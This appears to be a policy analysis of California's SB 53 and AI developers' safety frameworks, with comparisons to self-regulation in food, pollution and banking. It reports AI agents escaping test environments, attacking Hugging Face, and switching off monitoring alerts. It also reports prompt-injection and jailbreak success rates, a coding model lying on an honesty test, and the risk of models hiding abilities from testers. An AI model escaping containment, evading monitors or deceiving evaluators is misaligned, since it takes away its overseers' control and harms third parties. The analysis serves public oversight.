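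Gray Swan's clearest results are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, 94.3 per cent of the time. The user is the victim of a prompt injection, so these rates are only a rough guide to how well a model resists a malicious user. SaferAI had scored Google DeepMind's framework at 20 per cent and Nvidia's at 16, although attacks succeeded about 40 times as often against Nvidia's model. Part of that difference may come from extra protections that Google can add when it runs a model on its own servers. Either way, a better framework is weak evidence that a model is better protected.

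Developers now vet users more, mostly through the restricted releases. OpenAI's 2025 framework already listed access for vetted users as one of its three aims for misuse safeguards, along with resisting jailbreaks and monitoring use. The releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 went further, since at first only listed partners could use the models.

Outside testing is most advanced at the leading firms. The index ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of external testers, whereas xAI earned a D- in that domain and Mistral an F. But Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, describe a growing group of outside testers, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, that rely on voluntary agreements with developers for access. They also argue that such tests can show that a model has an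 ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, because a model that hid the ability would produce the same results. For misuse, a test in which the model helps a novice with a pathogen is therefore more convincing than one in which it does not.

In late 2026 OpenAI went further and announced that it would let evaluators work inside the company in some form, an announcement the blogger thezvi covered that December in *AI #197*. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment. Europe's enforcement powers also took effect in August, so regulation may have played a part, but neither California nor New York requires outside testing. The incidents and the public pressure that followed are likelier causes.

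Security of model weights is the hardest safeguard to judge from outside, because a journalist can try to jailbreak a chatbot but cannot test whether a spy could copy its weights. Even on paper, the firms differ widely. SaferAI's scores for security measures ranged from 0 for xAI and Naver to 74 per cent for Amazon, with Anthropic and OpenAI each at 40 per cent. No public evidence shows whether the Code's minimum for security, or SB 53's duty to describe security measures, has changed what companies do.

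### Developers that the American laws miss

Cohere and Magic, an American start-up, scored 8 and 11 per cent respectively, and both are probably too small for the state laws' full duties to apply. Their low scores may matter little while their models trail the frontier, but SB 53 would not require them to change their frameworks even if their models caught up. Cohere excludes some risks, such as models that copy themselves, arguing that studies of those risks are immature.

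A bigger problem is that the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still have no published frameworks, although Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu AI. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments in December 2024 to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A July 2025 revision added the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", which may refer to weapons. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results.

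Chinese law also requires providers of public-facing models that could influence public opinion to register them and pass a security assessment before release, which is more than any American state demands. The rules mainly target harmful content, discrimination and ordinary security failures rather than catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute attributes the few marks that Z.ai and Alibaba received largely to this regulation, and calls their deference to the government "complete passivity" on the gravest risks.

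All three firms release open-weight models, as does Mistral. This removes most of the protections that frameworks describe. Filters on the developer's servers do not apply to a copy running elsewhere, and a skilled user can retrain the copy until it stops refusing. Securing the weights is pointless once anyone can download them. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index's method does not suit how it develops models, NDTV reports. That is a fair objection to criteria written for closed products, but it supports stricter testing before release, since a developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public.

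Raising minimum safeguards at large American firms can do only so much against misuse, because a person who wants help with a weapon can pick whichever capable model is easiest to abuse. Better filters at Meta barely hinder that person if an equally capable open-weight model has none. The improvement helps only while the covered firms' models can do things that open-weight models cannot.

### Commitments that firms have weakened

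Two developers revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both lost marks for the changes. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to letting outside specialists test its safeguards. The final version, from August 2025, said only that xAI "may" give vetted testers unredacted copies of its publications. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that xAI may do so, and it dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. In July, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which according to one assessment exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

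Claim (b) predicts this change from firm promises to vague ones, but the change came before Newsom signed SB 53. xAI's lawyers may have had the pending bill in mind, but a simpler explanation is that the company had just released a model that failed the company's own draft test. The timing also counts against the Code, because at the end of July xAI had said it would sign the Safety and Security chapter, which requires measurable tiers and outside testing. Its new framework moved away from both.

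Google DeepMind's version 3.0, of September 2025, is harder to classify. This is the version that extended the framework to manipulation. Stelling and colleagues found that it also made several older commitments vaguer:

| Matter | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for speeding up AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration compared with historical rates |
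| Thresholds for hacking | Two, with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Updates to the safety argument for a released model | "Will" happen through further testing | "May" happen if monitoring shows a need |
| Who oversees decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Rivals' conduct | Not a factor | Can help to justify a release |

One revision therefore both broadened and loosened the framework. A company has reason to make both changes if it expects a regulator to check whether its framework covers a subject and to penalise it for breaking a precise promise. But Google DeepMind could have made the same changes because it found the old numbers hard to measure. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, adding that a firm can simplify its document while strengthening its practice. They were troubled that neither company explained its changes well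 enough for outsiders to tell which explanation applied.

SB 53's duty to justify material changes has since addressed that complaint, though it wouldn't have stopped either revision.

### Clauses that relax safeguards when rivals do

Several frameworks share the type of clause described in the last row of the table. By 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic had provisions for judging their safeguards against what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent protection, the extra risk from Anthropic's own model "would be small", and Anthropic might then lower its requirements. Meta's "uniquely enable" test has a similar effect.

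Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and two of them promise to run biological filters unless a rival goes without them. If the third releases its model unfiltered, the other two could switch off their filters without breaking their promises. The standard for all three would then fall to that of the least careful firm. SB 53 permits this because a developer that relaxes its safeguards under such a clause is still complying with its framework.

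The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that fixed thresholds would put a careful firm at a disadvantage when competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. The claim about extra risk also has some logic, because filters on the other two models prevent little if an attacker can already use the unfiltered one. But the argument fails when the models differ even slightly in ability or ease of use, and every developer is likely to see its own contribution as small. Stelling and colleagues suggest that firms may need some way of coordinating. A legal minimum that applied to all three would provide this, but the state laws do not contain one.

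The clauses predate the laws, so competition explains them better than fear of penalties does. Anthropic's, for example, was in the May 2025 version of its policy.

### Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge

In *Responsible Scaling Policy* 2.2, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In version 3.0, published in February 2026, it withdrew the promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that the least careful developers would then set the pace. It kept its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons.

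The old pledge was also weaker than its reputation suggested. SaferAI had scored it 50 per cent, partly because its section on models already in use was weakly worded, and its clause about rivals allowed an exception. Version 3.0 made that exception the general rule for the most expensive commitments.

Whether the reasoning is right depends on what a pause by one company would do. If the others carried on, Anthropic would lose its influence over the technology and the public would gain little. However, a pledge also puts pressure on rivals to match it, and that pressure disappears when the firm with the best reputation drops its pledge. The index's reviewers called this kind of retreat a "moving goalpost" that had undermined frameworks across the industry, and they also criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all weakened or dropped pledges. Anthropic and OpenAI have since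 endorsed an option to slow or pause development, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop together on terms each can verify. Neither has defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. SB 53 had been in force for six months by then, but it could not have replaced the disappearing promise to pause because it doesn't require a pause.

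SB 53's fine for breaking a framework could not have contributed directly to the retreat, because it applies to the frontier AI framework, and Anthropic's voluntary policy is a separate document. The law may have contributed indirectly through its ban on false statements, which covers what a developer says anywhere about managing catastrophic risk. A company that had privately decided never to pause alone took a legal risk by continuing to promise that it would. If that risk influenced Anthropic, SB 53 made its published policy both more honest and less ambitious. However, nothing in the company's stated reasons suggests this, and Google DeepMind had added its clause about rivals before SB 53 became law.

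Known examples of softening include Anthropic's longer testing interval in 2024, the xAI and Google DeepMind revisions in 2025, and version 3.0 in 2026. They are too few to measure a rate, but they do not suggest that softening sped up in January 2026, which would have supported claim (b).

### Separate documents for regulators

The promises the law does enforce are mostly in newer, less familiar documents. Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* in addition to its older *Preparedness Framework*. SB 53 plainly prompted Anthropic's document, which is the law's clearest effect on any leading developer.

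Stelling and colleagues chose to score the more comprehensive of Anthropic's two texts, which was its voluntary policy. So on the day California gained the power to punish broken promises, Anthropic's fuller set of promises was in the document that the main penalty did not cover. The division could matter sooner for OpenAI. Critics have accused it of breaking its own framework, and the state would first have to show that the promise in question was in the statutory framework.

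There is a reasonable case for keeping two documents, because a voluntary policy can include experimental commitments that a company would never make if each one exposed it to a fine. If SB 53 had required a single document, lawyers would probably have cut it down to what the company was certain to achieve, and the public would no longer have seen the rest. Anthropic could also revise its voluntary policy in February 2026 without having to justify the changes to the state, though it published a long justification anyway.

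The drawback is that a company can commit to little in the enforceable document while the voluntary one attracts the praise. Anthropic could have put its pause pledge in the compliance framework, where it would have had to justify dropping the pledge publicly under the statute and could have been fined for breaking it. Because the pledge was only in the voluntary policy, Anthropic could withdraw it without legal consequences. This fits the part of claim (b) about commitments being in documents that the state cannot enforce, although Anthropic made its pledge before the law existed and did not move it.

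It also affects how to read scored comparisons. SaferAI rated the text most favorable to Anthropic, which was reasonable for a study of the best that companies promise. A study of what SB 53 can enforce would have to score the compliance documents instead. Anthropic's lead over the median would probably shrink in such a study, even if no lower-scoring company had improved.

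## What happens when a developer breaks its own framework?

SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. Within six weeks, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had done so. It made further allegations in September, and OpenAI denied them all. In November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company over how it develops and tests its models, but he brought the case under two older and more general laws.

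### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, meaning roughly that it might remove the obstacles that keep hackers from working at scale. According to Fortune (2026), the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model rated High until it has safeguards to reduce the risk.

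The Midas Project accepted that OpenAI had safeguards against hackers, but said a High rating also required safeguards against misalignment. These are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

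OpenAI had anticipated the objection. In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous, because readers could think it required the safeguards for any internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over long periods. It had not found that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, so it concluded that it had not violated the framework.

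Whether OpenAI broke its framework depends largely on which of these readings is right. OpenAI was already monitoring how its staff used the model, but only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. That nearly amounts to admitting a breach if the framework required the safeguards for every model rated High, but not if it required them only for autonomous models.

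OpenAI's reading also depends on its finding about autonomy, which was shaky. The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of computer tasks, and on its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI was more cautious about hacking than about autonomy. It could not prove that the model had High hacking ability, but it applied the High safeguards because it could not rule this out. It also could not reliably measure the model's autonomy, but it treated the lack of evidence as enough to go ahead. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have been necessary on either reading.

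A developer can therefore avoid a demanding promise by concluding from its tests that the promise does not apply, as well as by wording it loosely. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He added that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. But SB 53 leaves these judgements to the company, and an outsider has little chance of proving one wrong.

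Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought the wording was not ambiguous. Gallagher, the Midas Project's vice-president, reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. But these are OpenAI's critics, and a court would also hear the company's account of what it had meant.

It is unclear how a court would interpret an ambiguous framework. When nothing else settles the meaning of a contract, California courts interpret it against the party that caused the uncertainty. A framework is not a contract, but the same reasoning applies because the developer alone chose the words. However, judges are reluctant to fine anyone for breaking a rule that could reasonably be read to allow what they did. SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally applies only to the act, not to a company's framework. If courts gave developers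 the benefit of the doubt, developers could use their own careless drafting as a defence, and their lawyers would have a reason to leave ambiguities in place.

OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, so the company could have published its preferred wording before it released the model. Instead, it explained what it meant in the system card and promised clearer wording in later versions. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". If companies can routinely use system cards to explain what their frameworks mean, they can narrow a commitment without treating the narrowing as a change that they must justify under the law.

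The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The dispute was about safeguards on the model's own behaviour. Nobody alleged a breach involving the filters against misuse, although the system card reported clear weaknesses in them. Testers spent 1,375 hours on earlier Codex models looking for jailbreaks that worked on every forbidden request in a set of six, and found six such jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to build one that succeeded on roughly 78 per cent of its test requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI planned to fix the jailbreaks its testers found but decided they were no reason to delay the release, arguing that jailbreaks would be hard to discover and that it could still detect and ban the people who used them.

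That may be a sound judgement. But since developers' frameworks set no maximum success rate for jailbreaks, critics had no promise to hold OpenAI to under SB 53. The law is much harder to apply to a filter that works some of the time than to a safeguard that is either present or absent.

### Similar arguments at xAI and Google

Other developers have also argued in their defence that a rule did not apply. In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later, although the model had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI replied that the threshold did not cover a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks loss of control is, if anything, a greater danger in models that carry out tasks by themselves, as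 coding models do.

Google's case, from February 2026, depended on whether a release ran on a new model, which outsiders could not check. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". That month it released a version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model, so that model's evaluations still applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the launch, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. She may be right, but giving the old model more time to reason could also have caused the large jump in score.

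### The missing risk tiers

The September allegations concerned a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI had published in May 2026. Under this framework, OpenAI is to assess each new model for the same four risks that the EU Code requires developers to assess. Each risk gets a tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards OpenAI has committed to. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had published no tiers for any of its three major launches since May: the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

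OpenAI denied any violation. It said that it invests heavily in assessing new risks and publishes the results in its system cards and frameworks. It had evaluated these models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. The company said that this framework remains the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, while the newer document explains how its practices match what regulators require.

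OpenAI presents the Frontier Governance Framework as a guide to its existing practice, but the Midas Project reads it as a list of promises. The Midas Project's view fits SB 53 better if OpenAI adopted this document to satisfy the law, because the law requires a developer to comply with its framework as well as publish it. The group also found a gap between this document and the Preparedness Framework, which has no separate assessment for loss of control. OpenAI could therefore follow the Preparedness Framework completely without assigning a tier for that risk.

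A court would need to know exactly what OpenAI had promised. Capital describes the framework as requiring OpenAI to assign tiers, while the accusation is that OpenAI did not publish them. If OpenAI assigned them privately, it might have complied with its framework. It would still be subject to SB 53's rule that transparency reports must summarise the results of such assessments where they concern catastrophic risk. That rule seems to cover a tier for loss of control but probably not one for manipulation, because the statutory definition of catastrophic risk leaves manipulation out.

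The missing tiers do not prove that Astra lacked protection. OpenAI's documentation for the model discusses whether people can control it and describes a system that monitors it for misaligned behaviour in real time. The Midas Project complains that nobody outside the company can tell whether these are the measures OpenAI's rules require. That matters because the main benefit of a published framework is that outsiders can compare it with what the company did.

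Vague wording helps OpenAI less here than it did in February, because a tier is either in the system card or not. The company could probably end the dispute with a short table. If it lost in court, the maximum fine would be $3 million if each launch counted as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier did.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued on November 16 over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use, the same safeguards in dispute in February.

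The cover of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which lets officials act against conduct that harms a whole community. SB 53 does not appear on the cover or in the opening paragraphs.

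They do, however, accuse OpenAI of conduct that SB 53 forbids. They allege that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite having evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. They also allege that it misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the unfair competition claim rests on those statements and on the agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

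The table compares what the state would have to show under each law.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | The developer broke its framework, made a false statement about catastrophic risk, or failed to publish a document or report an incident | The company engaged in an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | The company unreasonably harmed or endangered a community or a considerable number of people |
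| Role of the developer's own promises | They define the duty | They can show that the company misled people | They can show what the company knew |
| Main remedies | A fine of up to $1 million per violation | A court order, the return of money, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation | A court order to end the danger |

The last row probably explains much of the state's choice. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works and give up any profits from risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The penalty section of SB 53 offers only a fine. Suing under it would also have tied the state to the wording of OpenAI's framework, and the February dispute had shown how the company might defend that wording. To prove a nuisance, the state can instead argue that the danger to businesses and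 public institutions outweighs the value of unsafe testing, whatever the framework says.

The state could still use SB 53 in the case, because California courts treat the breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. It could argue that OpenAI broke its framework, and thereby SB 53, and ask for a court order, a remedy that SB 53 itself does not provide. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that complying with it protects the company from the other claims.

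Without such an argument, California's most serious action over a developer's safety practices would rest on rules that were available before 2026, and SB 53 would have contributed at most a set of published statements to test against the facts. Those statements would still help, because prosecutors can compare a developer's conduct with a specific framework more easily than with a blog post about taking safety seriously.

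OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory had found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards and a new system for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. IBTimes UK noted that no court had ruled on the allegations.

The complaint about being singled out has some support. The week before, four non-profit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as well as OpenAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the developers have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they cannot reliably control. The groups are seeking a court order rather than damages.

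Their suit matters for frameworks because SB 53 lets only the Attorney General seek its fines, while private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court let customers use that law to enforce a federal banking statute that gave them no right to sue. An outside group might therefore use it to get a court order against a developer that breaks its framework. The group would first have to show that it had lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the same court accepted the staff time that a doctors' association had spent responding to an insurer's policy, so this requirement is hard but not impossible to meet. A court might also decide that the legislature meant only the Attorney General to enforce frameworks.

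### Who can find out about a breach?

All enforcement depends on somebody noticing a problem. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. A company that misses an event cannot report it, and an employee or auditor will find no record of it, whatever the company's framework promises about monitoring.

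The Attorney General can demand documents, but his subpoena to OpenAI has produced little so far. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK dates it to October. The state alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The company did admit to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. When Bonta announced the suit, his office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, which suggests investigators still need help from insiders.

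Other states have also pressured OpenAI through requests. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, reports that 15 states demanded transparency from the company after the attack.

SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but most of those 80 episodes probably did not require a report because nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack might fall under the exception for models that use deception to escape monitoring and so raise catastrophic risk, depending on how the agents evaded oversight. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that it had discovered that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. That discovery fits the exception better, though OpenAI could still argue that it did not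 raise the risk of a catastrophe enough to count.

The public cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report on either event. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, and the office does not have to publish its first summary, with anonymous totals, until 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank with the state, but it also means the Midas Project could not have used any such reports in either of its complaints.

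Employees can see much more. In February, for example, OpenAI's monitoring staff and Safety Advisory Group would have known how solid the finding about autonomy was. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises the legislature for late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. Since SB 53 protects only employees who work on these risks, an engineer who maintained a test environment and noticed agents escaping from it might not qualify.

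The word "illusion" is somewhat too strong, because California's Labor Code already protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected breach of state law. Breaking a framework breaches SB 53, so that protection would cover the engineer too. But it does not cover a warning about something dangerous but legal. If a framework commits the developer to certain safeguards on every High-rated model, any employee who reports that they are missing is protected. If it commits the developer only to consider safeguards, their absence breaks no law, and only SB 53's narrower group is protected when reporting the danger. Vague commitments therefore leave fewer breaches to report and fewer people protected when they report a danger.

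Outside groups have produced the public allegations so far, mainly by comparing system cards with frameworks. This costs the state nothing, and the Midas Project has done it within days of a launch. But it works best against developers that publish the most. OpenAI disclosed that its wording was ambiguous, that its internal monitoring was limited and that it had no robust test for autonomy. A company that published a two-page card would have given its critics far less evidence.

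This kind of scrutiny also requires specific promises. Gallagher says that Anthropic's compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. If she is right, a reader, or from 2028 an Illinois auditor, could check every model Anthropic releases against that document and never find that a legally required safeguard was missing.

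## What happened when other industries' own plans became law?

SB 53 is too new to show the long-term effects of making companies write a safety plan and follow it. But governments have put similar duties on other industries for decades, and researchers have measured the results for factories, banks and websites.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts safety rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or methods, such as a particular filter on a chimney. A performance-based rule limits the outcome, such as the amount of a pollutant the chimney releases. A management-based rule requires the firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them.

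Performance-based rules need an outcome that officials can measure cheaply, while technology-based rules need firms that work in similar ways and keep the same methods for years. Management-based regulation suits problems that meet neither condition. Coglianese and Lazer give chemical accidents as an example. Serious accidents are rare, no laboratory test can show that a plant handles chemicals safely, and the plants covered by the federal rules range from refineries to public wastewater works.

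Catastrophic misuse of AI looks similar. Nobody can count the attacks a filter prevented, and a rule naming a particular filter could be out of date within months. But officials do not need to measure the final harm if they have a good substitute, and the share of jailbreak attempts that get past a filter might be one. The UK's AI Security Institute already measures this for some models. The case for leaving everything to the developer's plan is therefore weaker for filters than for, say, safeguards against a model escaping its developer's control.

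### When a firm has reason to plan badly

Coglianese and Lazer also model how a firm decides whether to plan. The firm pays for the planning first and only then learns whether the measures it has found would save or cost it money. Suppose planning has a 10 per cent chance of uncovering a change that saves the firm $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan without any law if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance of uncovering a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would make the firm carry it out at a cost of $2 million:

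(0.10 × $1 million) − (0.10 × $2 million) = −$100,000

The firm is now better off not looking for problems, so a government that enforces plans without checking how firms make them can end up with less planning than before.

When a firm would lose money on both the planning and the measures, the regulator has to check both. Coglianese and Lazer think this is the most common situation. Safeguards against misuse probably belong here, since the developer pays for them and outsiders get most of the benefit. If the regulator cannot judge the planning, Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to write plans that minimise their own costs. SB 53 gives California's Attorney General little basis for judging a framework, so Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts the vague promises discussed earlier.

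American food regulators struggled to check companies' own safety plans. In the 1990s they began to require meat and fish processors to identify the points in production where contamination could occur, set their own limits at those points, and keep records. The Food and Drug Administration visited each fish processor about once a year, but in about half of those visits the inspectors' chosen production line was not running, so they could only read the paperwork. Three years into the programme, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they were used to checking carcasses by sight and smell. They could judge whether a plant followed its plan, but not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, and 42 of them had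 not fully analysed their own hazards.

Even so, Salmonella in the meat fell by between 10 and 60 per cent, depending on the product. The plans may not account for the whole drop, because the department had introduced its own limits for Salmonella and E. coli alongside them and was testing meat against those limits. The figures also compare the industry before and after the rule, with no group of exempt plants for comparison.

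### Factories that had to plan for less pollution

The evidence from pollution is better because only some states required plans. During the 1990s, fourteen American states made factories that used toxic chemicals write plans for reducing pollution and file public reports on their progress. The laws did not set reduction targets. Massachusetts did not even require factories to carry out their plans, and it kept the plans confidential.

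Massachusetts claimed great success for its planning law, including a 41 per cent fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999. But O'Rourke and a co-author put the national fall in reported toxic releases at 45 per cent between 1988 and 1995, and credited a federal register of those releases that let citizens and campaigners put pressure on polluters. Several neighbouring states also did better than average without a comparable law. So a state's own figures cannot show what its planning law achieved.

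Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants that had to plan with plants that did not, across about 31,000 factories. The study controlled for differences between plants and firms, other regulations, the environmental views of each state's residents, and changes over time unrelated to the laws. According to Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on the grant that funded the work, plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by 30 per cent more than the others and were more likely to change their processes to produce less pollution in the first place.

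According to later summaries of Bennear's results, the improvement lasted about six years after a state adopted its law. Planning probably uncovered savings that managers had overlooked, such as a solvent they were wasting, and they then ran out of cheap improvements. That would also explain why plans worked where nobody had to follow them. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 per cent of Massachusetts facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

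Some of the reported fall in releases may not be real. Plants in Massachusetts had to report a chemical only if they used more than a set amount, and some reduced their use to just below that level. Stavins and Miller give the example of a plant that releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals. The next year it releases 495 pounds of the first and stops reporting the second. If the second release fell to zero, the plant's total fell from 1,000 pounds to 495, but if it stayed the same, the total fell only to 995. They estimate that up to 40 per cent of the state's observed decline in releases could come from reporting gaps like this.

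That estimate cannot be used directly to correct the 30 per cent, because plants in states without planning laws also faced the federal reporting threshold. But a plant that could escape the planning duty by using a little less of a chemical had an extra reason to do so. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on the same kind of programmes, adds that closer monitoring could raise or lower the releases that firms report, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures.

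The most important difference between pollution and AI misuse is the firm's own interest. A factory saves money by wasting less solvent, but a stricter misuse filter costs an AI developer money. Planning alone should therefore achieve less against misuse than it did against pollution, except where a developer discovers a cheap precaution it had never considered. A company writing its first framework may well find a few of these.

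Catastrophic misuse of AI is also harder to measure than pollution. Factories pollute every day and report it in pounds, so researchers could compare thousands of plants year by year. They could have found out within a few years if a planning law had failed. An AI developer will almost always have zero catastrophes from misuse in a given year, whether its safeguards are good or bad.

An average fall of 30 per cent also doesn't show which plants improved. Stavins and Miller expect plants that can make reductions cheaply to do so, and plants where reductions are expensive to do nothing further after planning. Economists like this because it gets the most reduction for the least money. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants a law to raise the weakest performers, since those may be the plants where improvement costs the most.

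In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash describe Robert Kagan's research on pulp and paper mills in four countries, which illustrates the same worry. Managers ranged from "true believers", who chose to go beyond the law, to "environmental laggards", who resisted even their basic legal duties. A laggard is unlikely to write an ambitious plan. Coglianese and Nash concluded that management-based methods can improve results but are too unreliable to be the main way of protecting the environment.

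### Banks that estimated their own risk

Banking regulators let banks' own calculations set a legal minimum. A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that losses fall on the owners before they reach depositors. Basel II, a set of international rules that regulators agreed in 2004, let a bank use its own models to work out how much capital it needed. The models estimated, for instance, the chance that each borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank had to hold.

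Supervisors had to approve the bank's models before it could use them. These regulators were specialists with years of lending records to check against, and loans default often enough to compare predictions with results. On all of these points, banking was a more favourable case than frontier AI is now.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2014) tested banks' own models in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, using records of individual loans in Germany. Banks there moved their lending to the new system in stages from 2007, so some loans were under the bank's own model while others were still under the standard rules. This let the researchers compare loans to the same company in the same year. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans under the banks' own models defaulted more often than loans under the standard rules, yet the banks held less capital against them.

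The financial crisis pushed defaults above what any sensible model would have predicted, but it doesn't explain the gap between the loans, because a crisis should affect a company's loans in much the same way whichever rules the lending bank applies. Behn, Haselmann and Vig also found that banks charged higher interest on the loans their models rated as safe, which suggests their lending staff knew about the risk the official estimates left out. The underestimates were larger where a bank had more to gain from them.

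*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2014) found a similar pattern in 115 banks across 21 countries. The banks' reported risk fell after regulators approved their models. It fell most at banks that were short of capital, in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers, and where one supervisor oversaw many banks that used their own models.

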